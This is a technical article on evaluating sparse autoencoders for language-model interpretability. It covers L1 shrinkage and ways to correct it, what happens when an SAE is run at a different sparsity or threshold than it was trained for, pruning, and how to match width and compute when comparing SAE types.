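On real language models, correcting for shrinkage closes only part of the gap between L1 SAEs and the newer types, and in one test only a small part. The rest must come from which latents fire and which directions the dictionary contains. The L1 penalty affects both during training, so no correction applied to a finished SAE can fully undo its effects.

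### Where shrinkage comes from

Take an SAE with a single latent whose decoder direction has length one, and an input equal to 1 along that direction. The activation $f$ is then also the reconstruction, and the L1 loss is

$$(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Setting the derivative, $-2(1-f)+\lambda$, to zero gives

$$f = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the SAE reconstructs the input as 1/2, even though it could reconstruct it perfectly. L0 is 1 in both cases, so the less accurate reconstruction is no sparser.

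If the input has strength $g$ instead of 1, the best activation is $g - \lambda/2$, or zero when $g$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty takes the same amount off every activation, so weak ones lose a larger share. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an input of 1 becomes 0.8, an input of 0.25 becomes 0.05, and an input of 0.15 becomes 0. In the last case the latent doesn't fire, so the error is a missed feature rather than a wrong magnitude.

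Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this result in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and noted that it does not depend on the frequency of the concept. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of entries in the vector, $d$, which changes the shrinkage to $\lambda d/2$. With the settings they used on Pythia-70m, a coefficient of 0.002 and 512 entries, the formula gives a shrinkage of 0.512 per activation. Without that division, the same coefficient would give a shrinkage of 0.001, so a coefficient means little unless the paper also states how it scales the loss.

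### Measuring the bias

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage in the gated paper with the relative reconstruction bias, $\gamma$. It is the number by which one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to make their squared error as small as possible:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}/\gamma' - x\|^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

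A $\gamma$ of 1 means no overall bias, and a $\gamma$ below 1 means the reconstructions are too small. In the one-latent example with $\lambda = 1$, $\hat{x} = 1/2$ and $x = 1$, so $\gamma = (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2$.

The results for the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B show how $\gamma$ changes with the penalty. The table pairs L1 and gated SAEs with roughly similar L0 values.

| L1: $\lambda$ | L1: L0 | L1: $\gamma$ | Gated: L0 | Gated: $\gamma$ |
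|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 10.8 | 0.715 | 10.1 | 0.997 |
| 0.00005 | 25.1 | 0.786 | 22.8 | 1.009 |
| 0.00003 | 50.3 | 0.841 | 55.2 | 0.994 |
| 0.00001 | 329.7 | 0.895 | 483.8 | 0.994 |

A stronger penalty makes the L1 reconstructions smaller. All 13 gated SAEs at this site had a $\gamma$ between 0.991 and 1.038, even though their penalty coefficients varied by a factor of 60. The gated paper found the same pattern on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B.

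An SAE can have a $\gamma$ near 1 and still be poor. One L1 SAE on the residual stream at layer 27 had a $\gamma$ of 1.022, but fewer than 2% of its latents were alive and it recovered only 47% of the loss. Some badly trained runs overshoot, including a gated SAE at layer 6 with a $\gamma$ of 2.56. The formula for $\gamma$ also uses whole vectors, including the decoder bias. If the average activation is large and the bias reproduces it, $\gamma$ will be close to 1 even when the latents are badly shrunk.

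Wright and Sharkey used a simpler measure, the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the input. In the first five layers of Pythia-70m, it averaged between 0.84 and 0.89. This ratio overstates shrinkage, because even an unbiased SAE produces vectors shorter than its inputs if its reconstructions are imperfect. If its squared error is 10% of the inputs' mean squared length, its reconstructions are about 5% shorter than the inputs.

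$\gamma$ also gives the saving from the simplest possible correction, which is to divide every reconstruction by $\gamma$. Squared error falls by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}-1\right)^2$$

In the one-latent example this is 1/4, which is the whole error. For a more realistic case, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.8 and the squared error is 20% of the inputs' mean squared length. The correction then removes a sixth of the error. So a 20% bias in the reconstructions can account for a fairly small share of an SAE's error.

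### Rescaling the latents of a trained SAE

Wright and Sharkey gave each latent its own scaling factor between the encoder and the decoder, rather than dividing everything by one number. They trained these factors without a sparsity penalty and froze the rest of the SAE. Averaged over the six layers of Pythia-70m, this reduced the squared error by 6% and removed 16% of the increase in perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss) caused by splicing in the reconstruction. When they trained the decoder as well, the figures rose to 9% and 24%. Continuing the original training for the same number of tokens gained less than 1% on either measure, so extra training doesn't explain the improvement.

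They had to leave the encoder frozen. Each time they trained any part of it without the penalty, far more latents became active.

Multiplying each latent's activations by a single factor can't fully undo shrinkage that subtracts a constant. In the example with $\lambda = 0.4$, a factor of 1.25 restores the activation of 0.8 to 1 but raises the activation of 0.05 only to 0.0625, when it should be 0.25. Adding 0.2 whenever the latent fires would correct both.

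The factors that Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning learned at layer 5 partly fit the formula. Weaker latents needed larger factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of the latent's average strength. The correction was almost unrelated to strength when measured as an amount added instead of a factor (−0.08), as the formula predicts. But latents that fired more often also needed larger factors (0.79), and the formula predicts no such relationship. Real latents overlap, which the one-latent model ignores.

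The gated paper's correction, "rescale and shift", adds the missing offset. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze all the weights of trained L1 SAEs, then learned a scale and a shift for each latent and applied them to the pre-activation before computing the latent's magnitude. Each latent still fires exactly when its original pre-activation is above zero, so L0 stays the same and the correction moves each SAE straight up or down on a plot against L0.

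The corrected L1 SAE has the same form as a gated SAE, so any remaining gap can't come from the activation function. On the MLP activations of the one-layer model, with L1 and gated SAEs of equal width, the correction removed the bias but closed only a small part of the gap in loss recovered. The paper attributes the rest to gated training learning better encoder and decoder directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, gives the same explanation.

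That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't fully establish it. The frozen weights include the encoder's biases, which help determine when each latent fires. If an L1 SAE has good directions but lets too many weak activations through, rescale and shift won't fix that. The gated paper suggests that pruning weak activations after training might close some of the gap.

### Refitting the active values

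Gao and colleagues used a more flexible correction to measure shrinkage. For each token they ran the encoder, recorded which latents were active, and discarded the values. They then searched for the non-negative values of those same latents that gave the lowest squared error, with the decoder fixed. If $A$ is the active set, the problem for one token is

$$\min_{f_i \ge 0} \Big\|x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i\in A} f_i\,d_i\Big\|^2$$

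Every local minimum of this problem is global, so gradient descent can solve it reliably. The solution has the lowest squared error possible with that active set and decoder, so no method that scales and shifts the activations while keeping the active set fixed can do better.

Refinement raised the activations of the L1 SAEs on average, which is consistent with shrinkage. In TopK SAEs the changes were smaller, with no average increase or decrease. Both types improved noticeably in squared error and in the language model's prediction loss, but refinement closed only part of the gap between the two types.

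Refinement also improves TopK, which has no penalty on magnitudes, so that gain can't come from undoing shrinkage. The encoder estimates every activation in a single pass, and overlapping directions make those estimates less accurate. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as trading some precision for speed, compared with solving a separate optimisation problem for every input. Refinement corrects both these errors and shrinkage, so the total improvement in an L1 SAE overstates the part due to shrinkage. The average signed change in the active values is better evidence of shrinkage.

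Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the experiment on a toy model that represents 32 artificial features in 8 dimensions. At an L0 of about 4, refinement cut the L1 SAE's squared error by 91.2% and raised its active values by 22.5% on average. It cut the TopK SAE's error by 64.8% and left its average active value unchanged. Bal's abstract calls the 91.2% a share of the L1 SAE's "reconstruction gap", but it is the reduction in the SAE's own error, not in its gap to TopK.

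A rough calculation suggests that shrinkage accounts for all of the L1 SAE's deficit in this toy model. Before refinement, the average errors over three seeds were 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. Applying the two percentages gives about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK, which would put the refined L1 SAE ahead. The exact figures are unreliable, because the calculation combines averages over seeds with percentages from a separate test, and the L1 SAE had slightly more active latents. The toy model also favours refinement unusually strongly, because four adjustable values are a lot for a vector with only eight entries, so Gao and colleagues' result on language models is the better guide.

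### Letting the active set change

Refinement keeps the encoder's choice of latents. Inference-time optimisation discards the encoder altogether and searches for a new set of latents for each activation, using only the trained decoder. Finding the best set is computationally intractable for large dictionaries, so Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) used a greedy method called gradient pursuit. It begins with no active latents and repeats these steps until it reaches the L0 that the researcher wants:

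1. Compute the residual, the part of the activation that the chosen latents don't yet explain.
2. Add the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Adjust the values of all the chosen latents to reduce the error, and set any negative value to zero.

Researchers can then compare two dictionaries using the same search procedure at the same L0, whatever encoders the dictionaries were trained with. This comes closer to testing the directions alone. Researchers can also trace a whole curve from one dictionary by changing the target L0, without training another SAE.

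| Correction | What it changes | What it keeps from the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Per-latent rescaling | one factor per latent | encoder, decoder directions, active set |
| Rescale and shift | one factor and one offset per latent | encoder, decoder directions, active set |
| Refinement | every active value on every token | decoder, active set |
| Inference-time optimisation | active set and all values on every token | decoder |

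In the gated paper, gated SAE dictionaries had a small advantage under inference-time optimisation at most L0 values, but the best L1 dictionary was only marginally worse than the best gated one. That L1 dictionary came from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 99, while the best gated dictionary came from one trained at an L0 of 20 to 30. DeepMind's earlier note had also found, using L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, that the dictionary trained at an L0 of 99 beat those trained at lower L0, even when inference-time optimisation could use only a few latents.

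### Do L1 SAEs learn worse directions?

The three types of evidence can be put into one calculation. For a given SAE type at a given L0, let $E$ be the error with the SAE's own encoder, $R$ the error after refinement, and $O$ the error with its decoder under inference-time optimisation. Then

$$E = (E - R) + (R - O) + O$$

Subtracting the same expression for another type of SAE splits the gap between the two into three parts: the differences in the error from wrong magnitudes, the error from the choice of latents, and the error that remains with each dictionary. Neither the OpenAI paper nor the gated paper gives all three numbers for the same SAEs, so the existing results can't simply be added up.

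A strong L1 penalty seems to damage the dictionary much more than a weak one does, which is a narrower conclusion than "L1 learns worse directions". Researchers who compare L1 and gated SAEs at an L0 of 20 are usually comparing a strongly penalised dictionary with a gated one that had no such handicap. Taking the L1 dictionary from an SAE trained at an L0 of 99 and replacing its encoder would remove most of the difference in directions. The gated SAE would still have a practical advantage, because its own encoder comes closer to what inference-time optimisation can achieve.

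Part of this may be an artefact of how L0 counts activations. L1 SAEs tend to have many very weak activations, which add to L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. An L1 SAE with an L0 of 99 may therefore have far fewer than 99 latents that matter, and may be more similar to a gated SAE with an L0 of 30 than it appears. Both DeepMind texts raise this possibility.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs without changing the activation rule, and found that the penalty changed which directions the SAEs learned. The paper's explanation is that an SAE can reconstruct the direction along which activations vary most with zero error using either one latent that points along it or several that point partly along it, but the L1 penalty is lower for the single latent. For example, two latents at 45 degrees on either side of that direction each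 need an activation of about 0.71 to reconstruct an input of 1, for a total of 1.41, while a single aligned latent needs an activation of 1.

With the penalty, SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned more similar dictionaries, even after the researchers removed that dominant direction from the comparison. So the penalty doesn't only harm the learned directions. Agreement between seeds is some evidence that the solution is well determined, although a shared bias could also produce it.

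None of these controls can show whether a dictionary contains the directions that the language model uses. Inference-time optimisation ranks dictionaries by how well a strong search algorithm can use them, and that algorithm may find combinations that no simple linear readout inside the model could detect. DeepMind's manual check of a few latents found no obvious loss of interpretability, but the search and the encoder chose almost uncorrelated values when activations were weak. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that several different dictionaries can explain the same data, and that fixing shrinkage doesn't settle which one is right.

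In Bal's toy model, where the true directions are known, TopK recovered all 22 of the features that the model represented well at an L0 of about 4, while L1 recovered 77% on average. At an L0 of about 9, both recovered only about a quarter, yet TopK's reconstruction error was still several times lower. One autoencoder can therefore have a lower reconstruction error than another without recovering more of the true directions.

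### Correcting every type in the same way

A fair comparison plots two curves for each SAE type, one as trained and one after refinement, and compares the types only at the same stage. Refining only the L1 SAE favors it, because the other types would have improved too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L1 has an error of 0.20 and TopK 0.15, and that refinement lowers them to 0.17 and 0.14. The gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03, so magnitudes account for 40% of the original gap. Comparing the refined L1 SAE with the unrefined TopK SAE would shrink the gap to 0.02 and raise that share to 60%.

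The uncorrected curves still matter because most people who use an SAE take the encoder's values as they are. Refinement requires an optimisation for every token, which makes it more useful as a diagnostic than as a replacement encoder. Rescale and shift adds almost no computation once it is trained, so it is a reasonable correction for an L1 SAE that someone intends to use. A test of architectures should apply the same correction to the other types, fitting the scales and shifts on one set of text and evaluating them on another.

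L0 has to be measured again after refinement because the solver may set some active values to exactly zero, which moves the SAE to the left on the plot. Every SAE type should also get the same number of optimisation steps, because stopping early may favour the SAE whose starting values were closest to the optimum.

Comparisons should report both squared error and prediction loss, because a correction can improve one more than the other. Wright and Sharkey's scaling factors recovered 6% on squared error and 16% on prediction loss. The critical survey adds that comparisons should record how the researchers centred and normalised the activations and what decoder column lengths they allowed. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether two papers' values of $\lambda$, or their activation strengths, are on the same scale.

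## What happens when sparsity at evaluation differs from sparsity in training?

A trained SAE can run at a different L0 than it had in training. The encoder computes a pre-activation for every latent, and a researcher can, without retraining, change the rule that decides which latents are active. An SAE trained with 32 active latents per token can run with 20 or 50. Each setting gives a different L0 and error, so one SAE can produce a curve on the plot of error against L0 that papers use to rank SAE types.

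Varying the sparsity of one trained SAE at evaluation produces a curve that is usually not the frontier for its SAE type. Each point on the frontier comes from an SAE trained for that L0, but the weights behind the test-time curve were trained for only one of its points. How much worse the other points are depends on the SAE type and on the rule used to set sparsity at evaluation, so a paper's choice of rule can change its ranking of SAE types.

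### Running a TopK SAE at other values of k

Gao and colleagues tested whether SAEs learn a progressive code, in which the most strongly activated latents give a rough reconstruction and adding weaker ones in order of strength keeps lowering the error. They replaced the activation function of trained SAEs with TopK at different values, $k'$, and plotted the error at each $k'$.

For SAEs trained with TopK, the error fell as $k'$, the number of latents kept at evaluation, rose to the training value, $k$. It fell slightly further just beyond $k$, as Makhzani and Frey also found in 2013, and then rose substantially. Delta loss changed less. The L1 SAEs gave a progressive code until every latent with a positive pre-activation was in use.

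The OpenAI team describes the TopK result as a sort of overfitting to $k$. A short calculation shows how it can arise. Suppose the active latents leave a residual $r$, and the new rule adds one more latent with activation $f$ and a decoder direction $d$ of length one. The error becomes

$$\|r - f d\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2f\,(d\cdot r) + f^2$$

so the extra latent helps only if $f < 2\,(d\cdot r)$. If the residual has a component of 0.5 along $d$, an activation of 0.8 lowers the squared error by 0.16, but an activation of 2 raises it by 2. During training, a latent outside the top $k$ adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the main loss never corrects an activation that would have been too large. Many of these pre-activations are probably large only because the latent's encoder direction overlaps with something that the active latents have already reconstructed. Latents ranked just below $k$ are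 often inside the top $k$ on similar tokens, where training does fit their values, which may explain the small improvement just past $k$.

Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and delta loss among SAEs of different widths at the same L0, but this relationship can break down when $k$ changes at test time. A paper that evaluates a TopK SAE well above its training $k$ could therefore report a modest delta loss and leave out a large increase in squared error.

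Lowering $k'$ also hurts performance, even though the code is progressive in that range. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using $k$ values of 32, 64 and 128. They then evaluated each SAE over a dense range of other L0 values. SAEs evaluated below their training $k$ tended to perform worse than SAEs trained for the lower value.

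Part of the reason is that many latents almost stop firing. Balagansky and colleagues counted latents that activate less than once in 100,000 tokens, and the count rose when they lowered $k$ from its training value of 128 to 64 or 32 at evaluation. In a dictionary of this size, the average latent is active on one token in 512 at a $k$ of 128, but only one in 2,048 at 32, and the latents that rarely rank near the top drop out first. The SAE then uses fewer of its latents than one trained at 32 would.

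Unlike TopK SAEs, BatchTopK SAEs kept improving when evaluated above their training $k$, at L0 values from 128 to 512. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to BatchTopK training, which already mixes different numbers of active latents across tokens. Comparing both types at twice their training $k$ would therefore tend to favour BatchTopK, for a reason that has little to do with how well either type works at its training sparsity.

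### Training for several values of k

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, Multi-TopK, adds together reconstruction losses for different values of $k$. One version is

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \frac{\mathcal{L}(4k)}{8}$$

With a $k$ of 32, the SAE reconstructs each activation twice, from its 32 strongest latents and from its 128 strongest, and the loss gives the second error one-eighth the weight of the first. Latents ranked from 33 to 128 now receive a gradient when their values are wrong. This was enough to produce a progressive code at every $k'$.

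Multi-TopK has a slightly higher error at $k$ than plain TopK because the same weights are trained on two objectives, and a comparison at $k$ measures only one of them. Plain TopK is therefore the right version to use in a test at a single L0, while Multi-TopK suits someone who expects to use one SAE at several sparsity levels.

Balagansky and colleagues' HierarchicalTopK extends the idea to every value up to a maximum $K$. Its loss averages the reconstruction errors from using only the strongest latent, the two strongest, and so on up to $K$. Each reconstruction adds one latent to the previous one, so a single pass can compute them all, and a training step took about the same time as a TopK step. Averaging over only every eighth value gave the same quality. Averaging over every 64th made the SAE significantly worse below an L0 of 128, although it extrapolated better above 128.

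A single HierarchicalTopK SAE with $K = 128$ matched or beat the separately trained TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs at L0 values up to 128. This looks better than the Multi-TopK result, but the two don't directly conflict, because Multi-TopK adds a loss term above the $k$ at which the OpenAI team evaluated it, while HierarchicalTopK adds terms below its maximum $K$.

Comparing one SAE's test-time curve with SAEs trained separately at each L0 is a demanding test, so the result is strong at 32, 64 and 128, where TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were trained for each L0. It is weaker elsewhere. At an L0 of 16, for example, the sparsest TopK SAE in the comparison was trained for 32, and one trained for 16 might do better.

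### From a fixed count to a fixed threshold

TopK at any $k'$ still gives every token the same number of latents. The alternative is to choose one threshold, $\theta$, for all latents and tokens, and keep every pre-activation above it. The SAE then runs as a JumpReLU SAE with equal thresholds, and the number of active latents varies from token to token. Varying $\theta$ traces another curve.

Gao and colleagues plotted both curves for the same SAEs. For SAEs trained with TopK, the count and threshold curves coincided only at L0 values below the training L0. Above it, the threshold gave higher error than the count. The two curves nearly coincided throughout for SAEs trained with Multi-TopK, and they also coincided for L1 SAEs.

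Overfitting to $k$ probably explains the difference between the threshold and count rules. If an SAE trained at $k = 32$ is evaluated with a threshold that gives an average of 40 active latents per token, some tokens might have 20 and others 80. At 80, the SAE is far into the range where extra latents increase the error, and this increase can outweigh any gain on the tokens with few. The count rule keeps 40 latents on every token, only slightly more than in training. Training with Multi-TopK removes the harmful range, which eliminates the difference between the rules.

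Balagansky and colleagues trained SAEs at an L0 of 64 and evaluated them at the same L0, selecting active latents both by count and by threshold. Changing from a count to a threshold lowered the TopK SAE's explained variance from 0.8577 to 0.8511, raised the BatchTopK SAE's by 0.0013, and hardly changed the HierarchicalTopK SAE's.

They describe these differences as insignificant, which may be true for someone who only wants to use the SAE, but the differences are not small for a ranking. The TopK SAE's unexplained variance rises 4.6%, from 0.1423 to 0.1489. Evaluating both types with thresholds instead of counts moves the comparison by 0.0079 in favour of BatchTopK, or about 5.5% of the TopK SAE's unexplained variance. In the Pythia example, the gap between TopK and JumpReLU was only about 3% at equal L0. That was a different model, so the figures don't transfer directly, but an unreported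 change in the evaluation rule can clearly have an effect as large as the difference a paper sets out to measure.

### Where an inference threshold comes from

BatchTopK needs a threshold at evaluation because its training rule compares tokens with one another. Keeping that rule would make the latents active on a sentence depend on which other sentences were in the batch. Barez and colleagues note that a global threshold removes this dependence.

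Bussmann and colleagues take the smallest positive activation that survives in each batch and average it over many batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{i,j}(X) \mid z_{i,j}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $z_{i,j}(X)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$. With their batches of 4,096 tokens and $k = 32$, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 activations, and the smallest is that batch's cut-off.

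An inference threshold is only approximately equivalent to the BatchTopK training rule, although *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which also trains with BatchTopK and infers with a threshold, describes the two as equivalent. BatchTopK adjusts its cut-off to keep the number of active latents fixed, so replacing it with a fixed threshold lets that number vary. The threshold is commonly estimated on the training data, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). If the evaluation text produces stronger pre-activations than the training text did, more of them will pass the threshold and L0 will rise above $k$. BatchTopK's main convenience over JumpReLU is that L0 can be set in advance, but the setting is exact only for training batches.

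Some researchers also use thresholds for TopK SAEs, which don't need them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trains TopK SAEs on about 25,000 examples, keeps a moving average of the cut-off during training, and uses that average as the threshold at evaluation because the $k$ strongest activations may be distributed differently on test data.

SAEBench's released TopK SAEs also come with a stored threshold. According to a footnote by Yin and colleagues, this threshold is the mean over tokens of the $k$-th largest pre-activation, and running the SAE with it gives the same mean L0. Yin and colleagues initialised their own activation function with this value, but they evaluated the TopK SAEs by selecting exactly $k$ latents. Someone else could run the same SAE with the stored threshold and report a different error for "TopK at 40".

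L0 can differ from $k$ under such a threshold, even on the text used to set it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $k$ is 40 and that there are two equally common kinds of token. The 40th largest pre-activation is 8 on one kind and 12 on the other, so the stored threshold is their average, 10. Weak pre-activations are much more common than strong ones, so suppose also that the number above a cut-off is inversely proportional to the cube of the cut-off. The first kind of token then has $40 \times 0.8^3 \approx 20$ active latents and the second has $40 \times 1.2^3 \approx 69$, so the average L0 is about 45 instead of 40.

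The mistake is harmless if the researcher plots the SAE at 45 active latents. Plotting it at 40 compares it with SAEs that use five fewer latents than it does. On the Pythia curve, which has a slope of −0.315, the other SAEs would have about 3.5% less error at 45 than at 40, so plotting this SAE at 40 would make it look better by about that much.

Bussmann and colleagues' estimate should suffer less from this problem, because a cut-off taken over 4,096 tokens varies little between batches. Balagansky and colleagues avoid it by choosing the threshold so that the average number of active latents on the calibration text is exactly $k$. With 65,536 latents and a $k$ of 64, one pre-activation in 1,024 exceeds this threshold. L0 still has to be measured on the evaluation text.

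Adding a threshold to a BatchTopK SAE also doesn't turn it into the SAE that JumpReLU training would have produced. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that BatchTopK's single threshold was much higher than JumpReLU's learned thresholds. As L0 rose, BatchTopK's threshold fell, as one would expect, while JumpReLU's thresholds rose. The threshold levels are hard to compare directly because the encoder biases also rose with L0 in both types. The more useful finding is that JumpReLU's thresholds varied more between latents at higher L0. The paper suggests that this lets each latent have a threshold near the right value, whereas a shared threshold can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

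### Pruning an L1 SAE

L1 SAEs are the type most likely to be disadvantaged when comparisons leave out test-time sparsity rules. The usual sweep lowers an L1 SAE's L0 only by strengthening the penalty. But a researcher can also train with a weak penalty, which leaves L0 high, and then lower L0 by discarding the weakest activations at test time.

The one-latent model of shrinkage shows why this could help. Suppose one activation contains three concepts with the input strengths from the earlier example, 1, 0.25 and 0.15, and each concept has its own latent, with no overlap between the latents. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ gives latent values of 0.8, 0.05 and 0, so two latents are active and the squared error is $0.04 + 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.1025$. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ gives 0.95, 0.20 and 0.10, so three latents are active. A threshold of 0.15 removes the third and leaves an error of $0.0025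 + 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.0275$. Both SAEs now have two active latents, but the pruned one has 73% less error.

Real latents overlap, which makes pruning less effective. An SAE trained with a weak penalty may spread a concept over several latents, so removing the weakest removes part of the concept. Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that a weakly penalised L1 SAE with TopK or a threshold applied at test time can beat one trained with a stronger penalty to a similar L0.

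Google DeepMind's interpretability team independently reached a similar conclusion. It applied TopK at test time using the SAE's own encoder, and the result supported its findings from inference-time optimisation. The team suggested training at a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability and reducing L0 afterwards, possibly just by keeping the strongest activations.

In the gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning might narrow the L1 SAE's deficit, but their baselines do not include a pruned L1 SAE.

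The size of the effect remains unclear. The OpenAI and DeepMind teams report it only qualitatively, without a figure for the typical gain, and "sometimes" doesn't specify how often it appears. An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows roughly how much improvement is possible. They took an L1 SAE on Pythia-160m with an L0 of 122 and fine-tuned its weights together with a flexible activation function, which learned a smooth jump near zero. The error fell 35%, from 2.60 to 1.69, at almost the same L0. The same fine-tuning with the ReLU left in place reduced the error only to 2.54. Pruning alone should gain less than 35%, because it can't adjust the weights or undo the remaining shrinkage.

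Pruning helps partly by reducing shrinkage. In the three-concept example, reduced shrinkage accounts for the whole gain, because refining the active values would give both SAEs the same error. A comparison that uses refinement should therefore apply it to both pruned and unpruned SAEs, or it will count the same improvement twice.

Pruning should also account for the lengths of the decoder columns. If every column has length one, activations are comparable across latents and a single threshold makes sense. Gao and colleagues left the column lengths free in their L1 SAEs for GPT-4 and included them in the penalty. In such an SAE, a latent with a small activation and a long column may contribute more than one with a large activation and a short column, so the pruning rule should rank latents by $f_i\,\|d_i\|$.

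An L1 SAE pruned with a threshold has the same activation function as a JumpReLU SAE whose thresholds are all equal. If a JumpReLU SAE beats the pruned L1 SAE at the same L0, the advantage must come from its separate thresholds or from differences in the trained weights.

### Reporting the evaluation rule

| Type | Rule in training | Usual rule at evaluation | L0 at evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
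| L1 | pre-activation above zero | the same | measured |
| Gated, JumpReLU | each latent's own learned cut-off | the same | measured |
| TopK | $k$ largest on each token | the same, or a stored threshold | $k$ with the count, measured with a threshold |
| BatchTopK | $B \times k$ largest in a batch | one global threshold | measured |

Researchers should report each SAE result with the $k$ or L0 the SAE was trained for, the rule that chose its active latents at evaluation, and the L0 that this rule produced on the evaluation text. If the rule is a threshold, they should also state how they estimated it and on which data. A label such as "TopK, $k = 64$" leaves out most of this, and in Balagansky and colleagues' test the missing details accounted for 4.6% of the error.

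For the main comparison, each type should be evaluated with the rule people will use with it, at the L0 it was trained for. The curve from varying one SAE's L0 at test time should not be used as the frontier for its type. A TopK SAE trained at an L0 of 32 and evaluated at 128 will make TopK look far worse than it is, and a BatchTopK SAE evaluated the same way will look better than the TopK one partly because it extrapolates better. Training several SAEs across the range of L0, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend, avoids both distortions.

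Varying the threshold at test time can still add to a training sweep. A researcher who has trained six L1 SAEs can evaluate each at 20 thresholds, which takes 120 evaluations and no further training, and then take the lowest error at each L0. This gives a frontier for L1 with pruning to plot next to the frontier for L1 as trained. The other SAE types should be pruned in the same way, since a weakly penalised gated or JumpReLU SAE might also improve. The SAEs and thresholds should be chosen on one set of text and their errors reported on another, because picking the best of 120 results on the same text would make the frontier look slightly too good.

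## Should width or compute be held constant?

Width often changes reconstruction error more than the type of SAE does. In the SAEBench figures that Yin and colleagues tabulate for layer 8 of Pythia-160m, the error of TopK SAEs at an L0 of 20 falls from 3.11 with 4,096 latents to 2.63 with 16,384 and 2.35 with 65,536. Quadrupling the smallest width reduces the error by 15%, while switching from JumpReLU to TopK at 4,096 latents reduces it by about 5%. Comparing a 16,384-latent JumpReLU SAE with a 4,096-latent TopK SAE would therefore favor JumpReLU, with an error of 2.90 against 3.11, even though TopK has the lower error at both widths.

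Sparse autoencoders of the same width can use different amounts of compute, because some types need more compute per training step than others. Types also differ in what fraction of their latents remain active after training.

### What a training step costs

For each token, the encoder multiplies a vector of $n$ entries by a matrix with $M$ rows, which takes $Mn$ multiplications. A dense decoder takes another $Mn$. An L1 SAE therefore needs $2Mn$ multiplications for a forward pass, and the backward pass scales in the same way. A gated SAE's second decoder pass brings its total to $3Mn$, 50% more than the L1 SAE's.

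A JumpReLU SAE needs the same $2Mn$ multiplications per token as an L1 SAE, plus one comparison per latent. TopK adds a partial sort to find the $k$ largest of $M$ pre-activations. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, the matrix products take about 4,600 multiplications per latent on every token, so the sort adds little to the operation count. The sort can still take disproportionately long, because accelerators run sorts less efficiently than matrix products. BatchTopK has to find its cut-off among the pre-activations of a whole batch, which is 268 million values for 4,096 tokens and 65,536 latents. The auxiliary loss for dead latents adds about 10% to a TopK training step.

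These ratios apply only to the SAE's arithmetic. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that much of the training time in their gated experiments was spent generating the language model's activations or reading them from disk, and Yin and colleagues found that generating activations took up most of each training step. If generating or reading activations takes 80% of the time, a gated SAE's 50% extra arithmetic lengthens training by only 10%.

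### Spending the difference on width

The gated paper matched compute by making the L1 SAEs wider, since they need less compute per latent. In the Gemma-7B runs, each gated SAE had 131,072 latents and each L1 SAE had 196,608, so both needed the same number of multiplications per token. (The appendix on training swaps these widths, but the main text and the tables of individual runs both list the L1 SAEs as wider.) At the residual stream sites in Pythia-2.8B, the team used much narrower SAEs because many latents had died in early runs.

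Rajamanoharan's team could instead have trained the L1 SAEs for 50% more tokens, but that would probably have helped less. The Gemma-7B runs lasted 300,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 1.2 billion tokens, and the loss curves generally flattened after just over one billion.

With compute matched in this way, gated SAEs had the better frontier on the one-layer model, at all 15 sites in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the MLP and residual stream sites in Gemma-7B. The paper concludes that at many sites gated SAEs need half the L0 for the same loss recovered, citing its Pythia-2.8B plots. The pairs below, from the Gemma-7B tables, allow a direct check because they recovered nearly equal shares of the loss.

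| Site in Gemma-7B | Type | L0 | Loss recovered | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 20 | L1 | 27.8 | 97.15% | 173,800 |
| | Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 127,700 |
| Attention output, layer 20 | L1 | 32.6 | 85.95% | 187,100 |
| | Gated | 14.8 | 85.85% | 120,700 |
| MLP output, layer 20 | L1 | 56.8 | 87.23% | 190,500 |
| | Gated | 24.4 | 87.81% | 131,000 |
| Residual stream, layer 6 | L1 | 25.4 | 97.90% | 76,400 |
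| | Gated | 4.3 | 97.83% | 127,800 |

At layer 20, the L1 SAEs needed 2.2 to 2.3 times as many active latents as the gated SAEs they were paired with. Most of their extra width was in use, since they had 36% to 55% more live latents. Dead latents therefore can't explain the gated advantage at those three sites.

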